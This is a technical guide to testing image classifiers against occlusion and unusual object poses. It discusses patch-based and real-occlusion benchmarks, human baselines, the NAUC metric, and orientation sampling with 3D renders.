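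A practical compromise is to slide one realistic patch over the object in small steps and record the accuracy at each position. On a 7 by 7 grid, this takes 49 runs per photograph. If the photographs show the object from the same side, averaging the results across them gives a map of the parts the classifier depends on. If accuracy on pistols is lowest when the patch covers the grip, then an ordinary way of holding a pistol is close to the worst case, and the average accuracy over random patch positions would be too optimistic.

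### Patch dropping

Much of the recent work on artificial occlusion goes back to *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021), which compares two neural network designs. A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, so its early layers combine only neighbouring pixels. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and can combine information across all of them from the first layer on.

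"Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers" divided each ImageNet validation image into a 14 by 14 grid and turned a chosen share of the 196 squares black. One version of the test chose squares at random, and two others used a separate network to pick squares on the object or in the background. With half the squares blacked out at random, a transformer called DeiT-S still classified 70% of the images correctly. ResNet50, a convolutional network of about the same size, scored 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes.

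One reason to doubt this result is that the black squares lined up with the transformer's own patches, so each patch was either intact or entirely black. Naseer and colleagues checked whether this mattered by shifting the grid and using squares of other sizes. The transformers generally stayed ahead, although one large model lost a good deal of accuracy when the grid moved. Their lead also shrank considerably when each square was a quarter of the image's width. The results for these large squares are more relevant when a rucksack or a door frame hides part of an object.

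The 0.1% also probably doesn't reflect missing information. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out squares in the same kind of images and recorded what a ResNet-50 predicted. Its predictions drifted towards a few unrelated classes, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The label often changed even when they covered the least relevant parts of the picture first. When they retrained the network on images with half the squares missing, its labels became much more stable. So the network was largely reacting to the black squares, and its score is a poor guide to how it would do with a car half behind a wall. The background control should expose this kind of error.

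Patch dropping has since become a routine check. *MixPro* (2023), for example, uses it to compare training methods for transformers. But transformers do not show the same large advantage in every test. *OOD-CV-v2* (2023), a benchmark of natural images, found that occlusion lowered performance more than any other condition it examined, and that switching from a convolutional network to a transformer made only a small difference.

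### Reducing the curve to one number

Comparing many models under many kinds of patch produces a lot of curves, and researchers often replace each with a single number. One option is the normalised area under the curve, or NAUC, which is the mean accuracy over all occlusion levels divided by the clean accuracy. If $A_0$ is the clean accuracy and $A_1$ to $A_n$ are the accuracies after each of $n$ equal steps, then

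$$\text{NAUC} = \frac{1}{A_0} \cdot \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \frac{A_i + A_{i+1}}{2}.$$

Averaging neighbouring points means that the first and last levels count half as much as the others. A model whose accuracy never changes scores 1, which makes a quick test of any program that calculates NAUC. (The version of the formula printed in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* divides by $n-1$, probably by mistake, and would fail that test.)

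The two models in this table are invented.

| Share hidden | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 70% |
| 25% | 80% | 68% |
| 50% | 60% | 62% |
| 75% | 30% | 45% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Mean accuracy | 55.0% | 53.8% |
| NAUC | 0.61 | 0.77 |

A is right slightly more often than B on average, and its accuracy is 20 points higher when nothing is hidden. B is still far more robust by NAUC, partly because it has less accuracy to lose. A classifier that gives every image the same label has a NAUC of 1, since covering the image can't lower its accuracy.

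Leaving out the division by $A_0$, as Gijzen and colleagues do, puts A ahead, but the unnormalised mean gives every level of occlusion the same weight (half weight at the ends), and objects never appear in those proportions in front of a real camera. At an entrance where 60% of objects are fully visible, 25% are a quarter hidden, 10% half hidden, 4% three-quarters hidden and 1% completely hidden, A would be right 81% of the time and B 67%. Behind a counter where the shares are 10%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 10%, A would be right 45% of the time and B 50%. These results can't be calculated from either summary number, so a test report should always include the whole curve.

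### Eighteen military vehicles

The vehicle study that uses NAUC is one of the more thorough recent tests of this kind, and it also shows how the number can mislead. Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, collected about 50 pictures for each of 18 classes of vehicle, mostly tanks, troop carriers and mobile artillery. They covered from 0 to 100% of the image in steps of 5%, using five patterns:

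- a solid panel that advances from left to right
- six evenly spaced vertical bars that widen
- randomly chosen cells of a 10 by 10 grid
- near-vertical streaks, for rain
- dots one to three pixels across, for snow

The researchers filled all five with the same mid-grey, so the "snow" tests the effect of fine fragments rather than of real snow, which is white and out of focus near the lens. The dataset is private, so nobody outside can repeat the test. It is also small, with roughly 540 pictures left for testing after some were set aside for training.

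Scattered patterns reduced accuracy more than solid ones, and the difference was largest when most of the image was covered. At about 80% coverage, one of the larger models lost 21.6 percentage points of accuracy under bars and 60.2 under rain. The rain's larger effect can't be due to hiding more of the vehicle, because evenly spaced bars and evenly spread rain both hide about the same share of the vehicle as of the image. The solid panel is a less fair comparison, because at low coverage it may hide only background.

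The researchers conclude that NAUC was higher for solid patterns in all their experiments, which is true of the averages but not of every individual pattern. For example, one small transformer had a NAUC of 54.5% under bars and 60.0% under snow. The boundary between the two groups is also unclear, because the researchers list the grid as scattered in one place and solid in another.

Fragment size is probably better treated as a continuous scale. Lu varied it from large chunks to fine specks and found that medium-sized fragments were hardest for both people and models. A tester whose cameras look through railings or branches should therefore try several sizes.

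The study can compare a convolutional network fairly with a transformer because two of the original CLIP models, one of each design, had the same clean accuracy, 34.8%. Dividing by it therefore can't distort the result. Under snow, the transformer's NAUC was 60.0% and the convolutional network's was 38.2%, and the gap under rain was just as wide. Under the solid panel they scored 74.8% and 72.2%, which agrees with what Naseer and colleagues found for large squares. The study suggests that fragments spoil the small neighbourhoods on which a convolutional network's early layers depend, while a transformer can draw on intact regions elsewhere. This explanation is reasonable, but the study did not test it directly. Both models also misclassified about two thirds of the uncovered vehicles, so neither would be fit for use.

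The next table gives results for larger models from two families, CLIPA and PE-Core, which differ in their training methods and data. The models in the first six rows are used "zero-shot", meaning they had no training on these vehicles. NAUC is the average over the five patterns. The last column is the mean accuracy, calculated by multiplying NAUC by clean accuracy.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Image width (pixels) | Clean accuracy | NAUC | Mean accuracy |
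|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE-Core B | 90 | 224 | 70.5% | 56.0% | 39.5% |
| CLIPA L | 304 | 224 | 55.6% | 65.1% | 36.2% |
| PE-Core L | 320 | 336 | 81.0% | 71.8% | 58.2% |
| CLIPA H | 632 | 336 | 65.2% | 69.2% | 45.1% |
| CLIPA G | 1,850 | 336 | 68.5% | 72.0% | 49.3% |
| PE-Core G | 1,880 | 448 | 88.5% | 76.6% | 67.8% |
| CLIPA L, linear probe | 304 | 224 | 84.0% | 57.7% | 48.5% |
| CLIPA L, fully fine-tuned | 304 | 224 | 93.3% | 62.9% | 58.7% |

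Within each family, larger models (those with more parameters, or adjustable weights) did better on every measure. The study attributes this to their size, but most of the larger models also received larger images, so some of the gain may come from seeing the vehicles in more detail. Differences in image size also affect the study's comparison of training methods. It describes PE-Core L and CLIPA L as having the same input size, but the models' names give widths of 336 and 224 pixels. PE-Core L's lead in NAUC is 6.7 points over CLIPA L but 2.6 over CLIPA H, which has the same input width as PE-Core L and twice as many parameters.

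The first two rows show the same problem as the invented models. CLIPA L's NAUC is nine points higher than PE-Core B's, but PE-Core B is correct more often. CLIPA G and PE-Core L have almost the same NAUC, but their mean accuracies differ by nine points.

This matters most for the study's findings on training. The researchers adapted CLIPA L to the vehicles using 16 pictures per class. Linear probing trained only a final layer that turns the network's output into labels, while full fine-tuning adjusted all the weights. They report that linear probing reduced robustness to scattered patterns, citing a fall in NAUC under snow from 54.0% to 36.0%.

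Clean accuracy rose at the same time, from 55.6% to 84.0% according to the results table, or to 88.0% according to the abstract. Multiplying each NAUC by its clean accuracy gives a mean accuracy under snow of 30% before linear probing and 30% or 32% afterwards, depending on which clean accuracy is used. Averaged over all levels of snow, the probed model did no worse than the original. Its NAUC fell because clean accuracy, the denominator, rose, and the researchers acknowledge that this is part of the explanation.

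That is only part of the explanation, though. A curve that starts almost 30 points above another but has about the same average must fall below it somewhere. With 30% of the image covered by snow, the probed model scored 43.1% and the original 49.1%. The difference is about 32 pictures in a single run, so its exact size is uncertain, but the probed model's drop from 84% to 43% is steep. A buyer would still prefer the probed model for cameras on clear streets, but might not where snow is frequent.

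NAUC is misleading for the fully fine-tuned model. Under snow, the model's NAUC was 44.5%, almost ten points below the original model's, even though it was at least as accurate as the original at every level of snow.

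## Testing with real occlusion and a human baseline

A curve from artificial patches shows how far accuracy falls, but not how much of the fall comes from lost information and how much a better classifier could avoid. To separate the two, researchers ask people to label the same images and use their accuracy as a rough estimate of what is possible. For example, if a classifier loses 17 percentage points when objects are mostly hidden, little of that loss is avoidable if people lose 15 points, but most of it is if they lose only 2.

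### The IRUO benchmark

Kassaw and colleagues made this comparison with the Image Recognition Under Occlusion (IRUO) benchmark. They started from OVIS, a collection of videos in which annotators had drawn a box around each object and graded how much of it was hidden. Cropping the objects from the video frames gave about 88,000 images in 23 classes, including cats, parrots, zebras and aeroplanes. The objects are hidden by whatever was in front of them during filming, often another animal of the same kind.

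The researchers split the data by video, with about 70% of the objects in each class going to training. The videos contain roughly 3,500 objects, with about 25 crops of each. If the researchers had split the images at random, almost every test image would have had near-copies in the training set, and a network could have scored well by memorising individual objects. This problem, called leakage, can affect anyone who builds a test from their own footage, so they should keep all frames from one recording on the same side of the split. Near-copies also make a test set look bigger than it is. IRUO's 26,400 test images show only about a thousand different objects.

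The researchers fine-tuned each network on unoccluded training images only. They chose the training settings by accuracy on IRUO and list no separate images for this. If they used the test images to choose the settings, the networks' scores are a little too high.

For the human baseline, 20 people each labelled 200 images from a subset of 552, with eight images per class at each of the three occlusion levels. About seven people saw each image. For each image, they answered a series of questions, such as whether an animal was present, until they reached one of the 23 labels. A session took about an hour, or about 18 seconds per image. The researchers then removed the two people who did worst compared with others who saw the same images.

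The first three columns of figures below show accuracy on this subset, and the last shows accuracy on the full test set. Mixup blends pairs of training images, and CutMix pastes part of one training image into another.

| Network | Design | Nothing hidden | Up to half | More than half | More than half, full test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompositionalNet | Built for occlusion | 67.9% | 54.3% | 44.0% | 32.1% |
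| VGG-16 | Convolutional | 75.5% | 67.4% | 55.4% | 43.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 76.1% | 69.6% | 58.7% | 46.8% |
| ResNeXt-50 | Convolutional | 79.9% | 69.0% | 62.0% | 49.6% |
| ViT-B | Transformer | 67.4% | 66.3% | 61.4% | 47.7% |
| DeiT-B with CutMix | Transformer | 88.6% | 83.2% | 73.4% | 56.7% |
| Swin-B with Mixup | Transformer | 94.0% | 83.7% | 77.2% | 59.7% |
| People | | 94.7% | 86.2% | 80.0% | Not tested |

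The best network, Swin-B with Mixup, was 2.5 points behind people when up to half of the object was hidden and 2.8 points behind when more than half was. Kassaw and colleagues give these gaps as 3% and 3.5%, which are relative differences. With 184 images at each level, either gap is about five images. The margin of error on Swin's score alone is about six points either way, so the true gap could be zero or several times as large.

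Most of Swin's loss is probably unavoidable, because people lost nearly as much. Between no occlusion and heavy occlusion, Swin lost 16.8 points and people lost 14.7. The researchers also tested whether people did badly only because they couldn't tell some of the finer classes apart, such as parrots and other birds. They merged similar classes and scored everyone again, and the gap hardly changed.

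Older convolutional networks trailed people by much more, but mostly for reasons unrelated to occlusion. ResNeXt-50 trailed by 18 points with more than half of the object hidden, but it already trailed by 14.8 points with nothing hidden. Kassaw and colleagues conclude that no network they tested had an advantage specific to occlusion, and that raising ordinary accuracy is one way to raise accuracy on occluded objects. All of these networks date from 2021 or earlier, so these conclusions may not hold for newer ones.

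CompositionalNet came last at every level except the first, where ViT-B was half a point lower. Kortylewski and colleagues, who designed it, had tested it on vehicles, and Kassaw and colleagues suggest that it performs poorly with IRUO's greater variety of classes and scenes. Deep Feature Augmentation, a training method meant to help with occlusion, also failed to improve ResNeXt-50, although Kassaw's team had to use their own occluder images because the originals weren't public. A vendor's claim that a network was designed for occlusion therefore can't replace a test on the buyer's own kinds of object.

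ViT-B lost only six points under heavy occlusion, much less than people did, but it was right less often than people at every level of occlusion. The ViT-B row may contain an error, because with nothing hidden the network scored 80.0% on the full test set, 12.6 points more than on the subset. Every other network's score differed by less than five points between the two sets.

Swin-B with Mixup fell by 29.7 points between no occlusion and heavy occlusion on the full test set, but by only 16.8 on the subset (last column of the table). The subset has equal numbers of each class and leaves out blurred and very small crops. More than 40% of the apparent effect of occlusion on the full set may therefore come from other differences between the images. In real footage, partly hidden objects are often also distant, moving or in a crowd, so a tester should compare them with visible objects of similar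 size and sharpness. Otherwise, the measured effect of occlusion will include errors caused by blur or small size.

### Fences and leaves

Kassaw and colleagues also report that networks do much worse than people on objects seen through gaps, such as those in a fence or foliage. They tested this by drawing grey grids, slanted lines or solid boxes over clear images, not with real fences or leaves. Swin did about as well as people when boxes hid most of the object. It fell further behind people with grids and lines, by about 9% at the highest level of occlusion.

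In another experiment, they covered half or more of the image with a regular pattern of small squares, and also tested a lighter pattern that covered a quarter. Squares up to 4 pixels wide hurt Swin more than people, but with 16-pixel squares there was little difference between them. Swin typically cuts an image into patches 4 pixels wide, so very fine patterns may spoil nearly every patch.

The military vehicle tests showed that scattered patterns cost more accuracy than solid ones. The comparison with people suggests that some of this extra loss is avoidable, but only five people took part in each experiment, and each labelled 50 images. If those images were spread evenly over three kinds of covering and four levels, each combination received about 20 answers, and 9% of 20 is about two. Lu's finding that medium-sized fragments were hardest for both people and models is evidence against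 the loss being avoidable. If a site has railings, it is safer to photograph objects through them than to rely on either result.

### Ranking models with artificial occlusion

Real occluded images are expensive to collect and grade, so artificial ones would be useful if testing on them led to the same choice of model. Kassaw and colleagues covered IRUO's unoccluded images with white, black, noisy or zebra-print boxes, or with cut-outs of other objects. They then ranked 14 networks under each kind of covering and under real occlusion. A statistical test strongly rejected the hypothesis that the rankings were random, and the researchers concluded that artificial occlusion is a reasonable substitute for real occlusion when comparing models.

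That test is easy to pass because the networks' accuracy under light real occlusion ranged from 51% to 76%, and almost any sensible test would put the worst ones near the bottom. The correlation between two rankings is more informative. It is 1 if they agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. The values below are calculated from the published ranks.

| Ranking compared with real occlusion | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden |
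|---|---|---|
| Black boxes | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| White boxes | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Noisy boxes | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Cut-out objects | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Zebra-print boxes | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| No covering at all | 0.98 | 0.93 |

The rankings mostly agree, but ordinary accuracy on clear images predicted the real ranking about as well as the best artificial test, and better under light occlusion. A buyer who only needed to choose among these networks could have skipped the artificial tests. The 14 networks are variants of only seven designs, so these correlations would probably change with a different selection. Still, it is surprising that cut-outs of real objects, the most lifelike covering, predicted the real ranking less well than plain boxes.

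An individual network's rank can also change a lot between real and artificial occlusion. ViT-B ranked eighth under light real occlusion, with 65.9% accuracy, but last under every artificial covering, with 36.7% under black boxes. Someone using the black-box test to shortlist networks would have rejected ViT-B for a weakness that had little to do with real scenes.

Accuracy under artificial occlusion is a poor guide to accuracy under real occlusion. When more than half of the object was hidden, Swin-B with Mixup scored between 73.1% and 79.3% under the artificial coverings but 59.7% under real occlusion. This is partly because the artificial images started as clear views, without the blur and crowding that often accompany real occlusion. A pass mark based on artificial patches would therefore be too easy to reach.

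Engineers also risk improving a model for the wrong kind of covering. Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models*, tested a network with an added memory that fills in missing features. The memory raised accuracy from 40.9% to 46.8% on images covered by plain masks, but lowered it from 48.6% to 46.0% on images covered by pasted pictures of real objects.

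Artificial patches are still better for finding out which part of an object matters, or what size of fragment does the most harm. Testing with real occlusion is necessary to estimate how often the system will be right, and to choose between two products with similar scores.

### Why comparisons with people disagree

Zhu and colleagues found a far larger gap between people and networks than IRUO did. Their test had 500 images of vehicles in five classes. Two to four cut-outs of animals, furniture or other objects covered part of each vehicle, and in about three quarters of the images they hid 60 to 80% of it. People scored 93.3%. Of the standard networks, VGG16 scored 62.6%, ResNet-18 54.0% and AlexNet 50.0%, although all three scored about 90% or more on the uncovered vehicles.

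Those networks are now outdated, and the human score is generous. The 25 participants typed the names of the objects without knowing the five classes. The researchers then left out 5,359 answers, 22% of the usable total, because they matched none of the classes or more than one. The networks always had to choose one of the five classes, and all their answers counted. Counting all the excluded human answers as wrong would lower the human score to 73%, but that would be too harsh, because someone who typed "vehicle" might well have picked the right class from a list.

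Participants also had unlimited time. Tousi and colleagues instead showed each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a patterned image. Their 27 participants and 24 networks sorted the same images into 16 categories, with circular masks leaving as little as 7% of the picture visible. Several models beat people. Vision-language models did best under heavy masking, but a model trained only on images (more than 100 million) also beat people.

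The short viewing time probably handicapped the participants. According to *Beyond core object recognition*, recurrent processing, in which later stages of the visual system send signals back to earlier ones, plays a major role in recognising occluded objects. A pattern shown straight after the picture can interrupt this processing. Tousi and colleagues' result therefore applies to people who get only a glimpse, not to a reviewer who can study a still image for ten seconds.

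It is also a reason not to treat a human score as the maximum possible accuracy. *Visual Recognition Models for Scenes of Partial Object Occlusion* (Kassaw, 2025) describes the IRUO human study as an estimate of that maximum. The average person probably scores below it, even with plenty of time, because a group's majority answer is usually better than its average member's.

Models can also differ in the kinds of mistakes they make, which accuracy doesn't measure. In the study by Tousi and colleagues, vision-language models tended to make mistakes that a person might make, such as taking a truck for a car. Models trained on images alone tended to favour certain categories, including "clock" and "bottle", whose shapes resemble the circular masks. Even the two models whose confusions were most like people's agreed with people only about half as much as people agreed with one another. The kinds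 of mistakes matter as much as accuracy in a system with human reviewers, because a reviewer knows roughly which objects look alike to people but can't anticipate a mistake caused by the shape of the hidden area.

A tester can look for such differences by comparing how hard each kind of covering is for people and for the model. In *Naturalistic dataset augmentations lead to more human-like recognition of occluded objects* (Coggan and Tong, 2024), 30 people saw 752 greyscale pictures in eight categories for a tenth of a second each. Nine types of occluder, including bars, polka dots and mud splashes, left 10% to 80% of the picture visible, at six levels. The researchers trained four copies of one network: one on ordinary images, one on images overlaid with computer-generated shapes, one on images overlaid with plain silhouettes of natural objects, and one on images overlaid with natural objects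 in their original textures.

All three kinds of covering raised accuracy, but the gains are hard to compare because some training shapes resembled the test shapes more than others did. Only the natural shapes made the network's strengths and weaknesses across the nine types more like people's, and keeping the textures increased the similarity further. The best version accounted for only half of the explainable variation in people's results. A related abstract, *Naturalistic dataset augmentation and self-supervised learning lead to more human-like recognition* (Coggan and Tong, 2024), reports that computer-generated shapes made the network more like people on individual images but less like them across types of occluder.

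Colour also affects people and models differently. In *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026) partly covered objects with horizontal bars that were black, matched the object or matched the scene. They showed 165 people a partly covered picture for 150 milliseconds, then a clear one, and asked whether both showed the same kind of object. People were right 87.4% of the time with black bars, 87.1% with object colours and 85.5% with scene colours. Only the difference between black and scene colours was statistically significant. The older convolutional networks showed the opposite pattern, doing worst with black bars. Testing with black patches may therefore underestimate how well such a network recognises objects behind a hedge or a coat that blends in.

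The human scores are not comparable with the networks' scores, because people could get half the answers right by guessing, while the networks had to choose among 1,000 labels. If people recognised the object in some trials and guessed in the rest, a score of 87.4% would mean they recognised it in about 75% of trials.

### Newer models and moving pictures

Tests of more recent vision-language models mostly ask questions about a scene instead of asking for a label. *CAPTURe* (2025) tested how well people and models count objects in a partly covered pattern. On real photographs, people's average error was 3.79%, while GPT-4o, the best model tested, had an error of 14.75%. Covering part of the pattern had raised GPT-4o's error by only 1.41 points, so most of its error came from counting rather than occlusion. Both the model and the people therefore need a baseline on uncovered images.

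*Beyond the Visible* reports that 22 models did much worse than people on questions about occlusion, with Gemini 2.5 Pro the best of the models. Its human baseline came from three volunteers who each answered 500 questions, with no overlap between their sets, so it is hard to tell whether a low score came from carelessness or harder questions. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so neither result shows how current models would do.

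The gap can be much larger for video. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026), five people correctly answered 97% of one set of questions both with and without occlusion, while no model scored above 35%. However, they had watched the uncovered videos first and may have remembered some answers despite the interval between sessions.

Motion also reveals different parts of an object over time. In *Towards Reconstructing and Recognizing Objects behind Fragmented Occlusion using Video*, Pflugfelder, Lindenbaum and Cremers (2026) aligned successive frames of a moving object and averaged them, which made the object clearer and blurred the foliage in front of it. Classifying the averaged image instead of a single frame reduced errors by 68% when about 90% of the object was hidden. They did not test people, but they cite psychological research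 suggesting that human vision also combines information over time. A human baseline measured on still images may therefore underestimate how well a guard watching live video would perform, but it is the right comparison for a reviewer who receives a single image, as in school gun detection.

### Running a small human baseline

Five colleagues and 200 crops are enough for a useful first comparison. The colleagues should see the same crops as the model, with the same amount of background. If the model receives images 224 pixels wide, the tester should shrink the crops to that size before enlarging them on a screen. Otherwise people may succeed because they see more detail than the model.

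They should also choose from the same list of labels as the model, visible throughout, and give an answer even when unsure. If the tester allows "can't tell", the model needs an equivalent, such as a confidence threshold below which it gives no label. Showing participants a few clear examples of each class beforehand makes the comparison fairer, because the model has usually trained on hundreds or thousands. These examples must come from recordings not used in the test.

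Nobody should see the same object both covered and uncovered, because the clear view reveals the answer. King and colleagues made several versions of their test so that each person saw a given picture under only one condition. At least three people should label each crop, which makes careless answers easier to spot. Testers should write down the rule for excluding participants before the test starts, and report the human score with and without the exclusions.

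The human baseline should include the viewing time along with the score. People should have as long as they like if the test is meant to estimate how much of the model's loss is avoidable, but only as long as a reviewer takes in practice if it is meant to show whether reviewers would catch the model's mistakes.

Because people and model label the same crops, the tester can compare them image by image. Let $b$ be the number of crops that most people get right and the model gets wrong, and $c$ the number for which the reverse is true. With $n$ crops, the gap is

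$$\frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{with a standard error of about } \frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}.$$

If $b$ is 24, $c$ is 10 and $n$ is 200, people are 7 points ahead, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 13 points. The 24 crops are worth examining one by one, because they show objects that people could recognise from the visible part. If most of them show a hand around a grip, the tester has found a specific fault to report to the vendor.

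## Testing rotated objects with 3D models

Researchers use 3D models to test poses because a program can cover part of an object in an existing photograph but can't turn the object round to show the other side. A 3D model is a computer file that describes an object's shape and surface. Rendering software can draw it from any angle, so one model of a pistol can supply thousands of pictures, or renders, each with an exactly known yaw, pitch and roll.

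### From a 3D model to a map of accuracy

Websites offer 3D models of most everyday objects, but many look too crude to use. For *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018), Alcorn, Li and colleagues bought about 100 models and kept 30. For *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022), Abbas and Deny kept 17 of about 30.

Both teams first checked that a classifier could recognise each object in its usual pose. Otherwise, it might mislabel a tilted bus only because the 3D model doesn't look much like a bus. Alcorn's team rendered every object upright from 12 directions at each of three distances. Inception-v3, a convolutional network from Google, labelled 83.23% of these views correctly, compared with 77.45% of ImageNet's photographs. Abbas and Deny kept an object only if ResNet-50 correctly labelled more than 90% of its renders within 10 degrees of upright.

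Misclassified photographs should stay in the test set because they still show real objects, but misclassified upright renders can be removed because the 3D model may be bad. This filtering also removes objects that really are difficult for the classifier, so the remaining set is a little too easy. People, or a classifier that isn't being compared, should do the filtering. ResNet-50 was both the filter and one of the networks tested, so its 93% accuracy on upright renders was close to guaranteed.

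The tester then centres the object in the picture, fixes its distance and renders it in many orientations. Steps of 10 degrees give 36 yaws, 36 rolls and 19 pitches, since pitch only has to run from −90 to 90 degrees. That makes 24,624 renders per model. The results are easiest to read as coloured grids, one for each roll, with yaw along one side and pitch along the other. Such a grid would show, for example, how far a pistol's barrel can turn towards the camera before the classifier stops recognising the gun.

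Adding more 3D models improves the test more than rotating each model in smaller steps, because ten thousand renders of one pistol still show only one pistol. When Abbas and Deny replaced natural backgrounds with plain grey, most networks became less accurate on rotated objects, but the best ones became more accurate. A tester should therefore use pictures of the actual site as backgrounds, and plain grey as a control. A pistol floating in a corridor is also unrealistic, and rendering it with and without a hand around the grip would show how much of any loss in accuracy comes from the hand.

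### Sampling orientations evenly

A grid of 24,624 renders is manageable for one model but not for fifty, so testers often draw orientations at random. But choosing yaw, pitch and roll separately, with every angle equally likely, does not sample orientations evenly.

Suppose the software rolls a bus about its long axis, then pitches it, then turns it about the vertical (yaw). At a pitch of 90 degrees the bus stands on end, so roll and yaw both spin it about the same vertical line. In one-degree steps, the 129,600 combinations of roll and yaw then produce only 360 different orientations. Samples cluster near that pitch, just as points with randomly chosen latitudes and longitudes do near the poles of a globe.

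To sample evenly, the density of samples has to be proportional to $|\cos(\text{pitch})|$. The correction takes one line of code. Yaw and roll stay uniform over the full circle, and pitch comes from a random number $u$:

$$u \sim \text{Uniform}(-1,\,1), \qquad \text{pitch} = \arcsin u.$$

With three uniform angles, the front of the bus points within 30 degrees of straight up or straight down in a third of the samples. With the correction, this happens in 13.4% of them. A tester who has already rendered thousands of images with uniform angles, or on a regular grid, can keep them and weight each result instead. If $p_i$ is the pitch of render $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 when the classifier gets it right and 0 otherwise, then

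$$A = \frac{\sum_i |\cos p_i|\, c_i}{\sum_i |\cos p_i|}.$$

Sampling orientations evenly makes an upside-down bus as likely as an upright one, which is unrealistic. The share of evenly sampled orientations in which the top of an object points within an angle $\alpha$ of straight up is $(1-\cos\alpha)/2$, or 6.7% for 30 degrees. A classifier that always recognised buses tilted up to 30 degrees and never beyond would therefore score 6.7%, even though it might work well at a bus station. An average over all orientations is useful for comparing classifiers, but to predict performance at a site, the tester has to weight the map by how often each pose occurs there.

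### Thirty objects in random poses

Alcorn and colleagues chose objects from 30 ImageNet classes, 20of them vehicles and the rest mostly things found in a street, such as a traffic light, a park bench and an umbrella. They rendered each object in a million random poses under each of three lighting settings, then ran Inception-v3 on the resulting 90 million images.

Across the 30 objects, the median accuracy was 3.09% and the mean was 7.1%. Accuracy ranged from 0.29% for the jeep to 49.88% for the umbrella. The researchers summarise this as networks misclassifying 97% of the pose space.

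That figure comes from poses that varied in horizontal position, vertical position and distance as well as yaw, pitch and roll, so it is not the chance of an error when somebody only turns an object at random. Distance varied over a range of 28 units. In a second set-up, matched to the first as closely as the researchers could manage, it ran from 2 to 30 units, while the upright views that Inception-v3 had recognised so well were 4, 6 and 8 units away. If the main experiment used the same distances and lens, about 79% of its samples put the object farther away than any of those upright views, and in half of all samples the object would have looked at most half as wide as in the farthest upright view. Other samples put the object so near the edge of the picture that part of it could fall outside.

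A separate experiment shows how much distance mattered. Alcorn's team started with 100 correctly classified poses of each object, then gave one of the six numbers new random values and kept the other five constant.

| What changed | Median share of new poses misclassified |
|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 42% |
| Vertical position | 49% |
| Yaw | 69% |
| Distance | 81% |
| Roll | 81% |
| Pitch | 83% |

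Changing the distance caused as many errors as changing the roll, so 97% can't be the error rate for rotation alone. Changing only the yaw, pitch or roll still caused many errors.

Some further evidence points to rotation. The researchers repeated the random sampling on five balls, still varying distance and position. Inception-v3 misclassified three footballs only 4 to 5% of the time. Its error rate was much higher for a volleyball (47%) and a ping-pong ball (48%), but the wrong labels were often reasonable, such as "golf ball". Small images therefore caused few errors when the object had a distinctive pattern and looked much the same from every side. However, a football may simply be easier to recognise at a distance than an ambulance. Repeating the original experiment with distance fixed would show how much each factor contributed.

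The way Alcorn and colleagues sampled angles also lowered the score. They drew all three angles uniformly, which leaves an object within 30 degrees of upright in only about 4.4% of samples. An accuracy of 3.09% is therefore roughly what we would expect from a network that recognised most vehicles when they were upright and hardly ever otherwise.

The same study is often cited for the claim that a turn of 8 to 10 degrees can cause an error. For each correctly classified starting pose, the researchers recorded the smallest change that led to a wrong label. The medians were 10.31 degrees for yaw, 8.02 for pitch and 9.17 for roll, so many poses needed an even smaller turn. But the starting poses were random ones that the network happened to get right, and many were probably already close to poses it would get wrong. The figures therefore don't mean that an upright bus becomes unrecognisable when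 it tilts by 8 degrees. To measure how far an object can turn from its usual pose before the label becomes wrong, a tester can start from that pose and turn the object one degree at a time.

### Searching for the worst pose

Random sampling estimates how often a classifier fails. If it makes no errors on 300 orientations sampled uniformly at random, its failure rate is probably below 1%, because a classifier with a 1% failure rate would have only about a 5% chance of making no errors. But 300 random renders would usually miss a failing region that covers one orientation in a thousand, so finding the worst pose requires a search, as it does with patches.

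The simplest search is trial and error. The program turns the object slightly one way and then the other, renders both views, and checks which turn reduces the classifier's confidence in the correct label. It keeps that turn, does the same for the other angles, and repeats until the classifier's predicted label changes.

Alcorn and colleagues used this method for the harder task of making the network give a particular wrong label. For each object, they chose the 50 wrong labels that came up most often under random sampling and made 50 attempts at each. Starting from the best of 300 random poses, the search reached the chosen label in a median of 92% of attempts, compared with 78% for further random sampling. A third method, which used a purpose-built renderer to calculate the best direction, succeeded in only 32%, though that renderer's lighting and level of detail were slightly different.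 These percentages measure how often a search found errors that the researchers already knew the network could make, so they are not failure rates.

If only the three rotation angles vary, a coarse grid over all orientations, followed by finer steps around the worst cells, will find any failing region of reasonable size. A search algorithm becomes worthwhile when distance, lighting and the position of a hand vary as well, because a grid over all of them would be enormous.

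The range of angles at which a classifier fails matters more than its confidence in the wrong answer. If it misclassifies a pistol at one exact orientation but not 3 degrees to either side, a moving hand will pass through that orientation within a frame or two. If it fails on every view within 25 degrees of end-on, a person walking towards the camera and aiming the pistol at it may never trigger an alert. After finding a pose that fails, the tester should render nearby poses and, if they fail too, photograph a real object or a replica in that pose.

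Different networks often misclassify the same poses, so a tester can look for candidates on a freely available classifier before spending time on a vendor's product. Alcorn's team gave two other networks trained on ImageNet the poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with high confidence. AlexNet got 99.9% of them wrong and ResNet-50 got 99.4% wrong. This is weaker evidence of shared failures than it first appears, because AlexNet also misclassified 99.67% of ordinary random poses in another part of the study, so it would have failed on nearly any selection.

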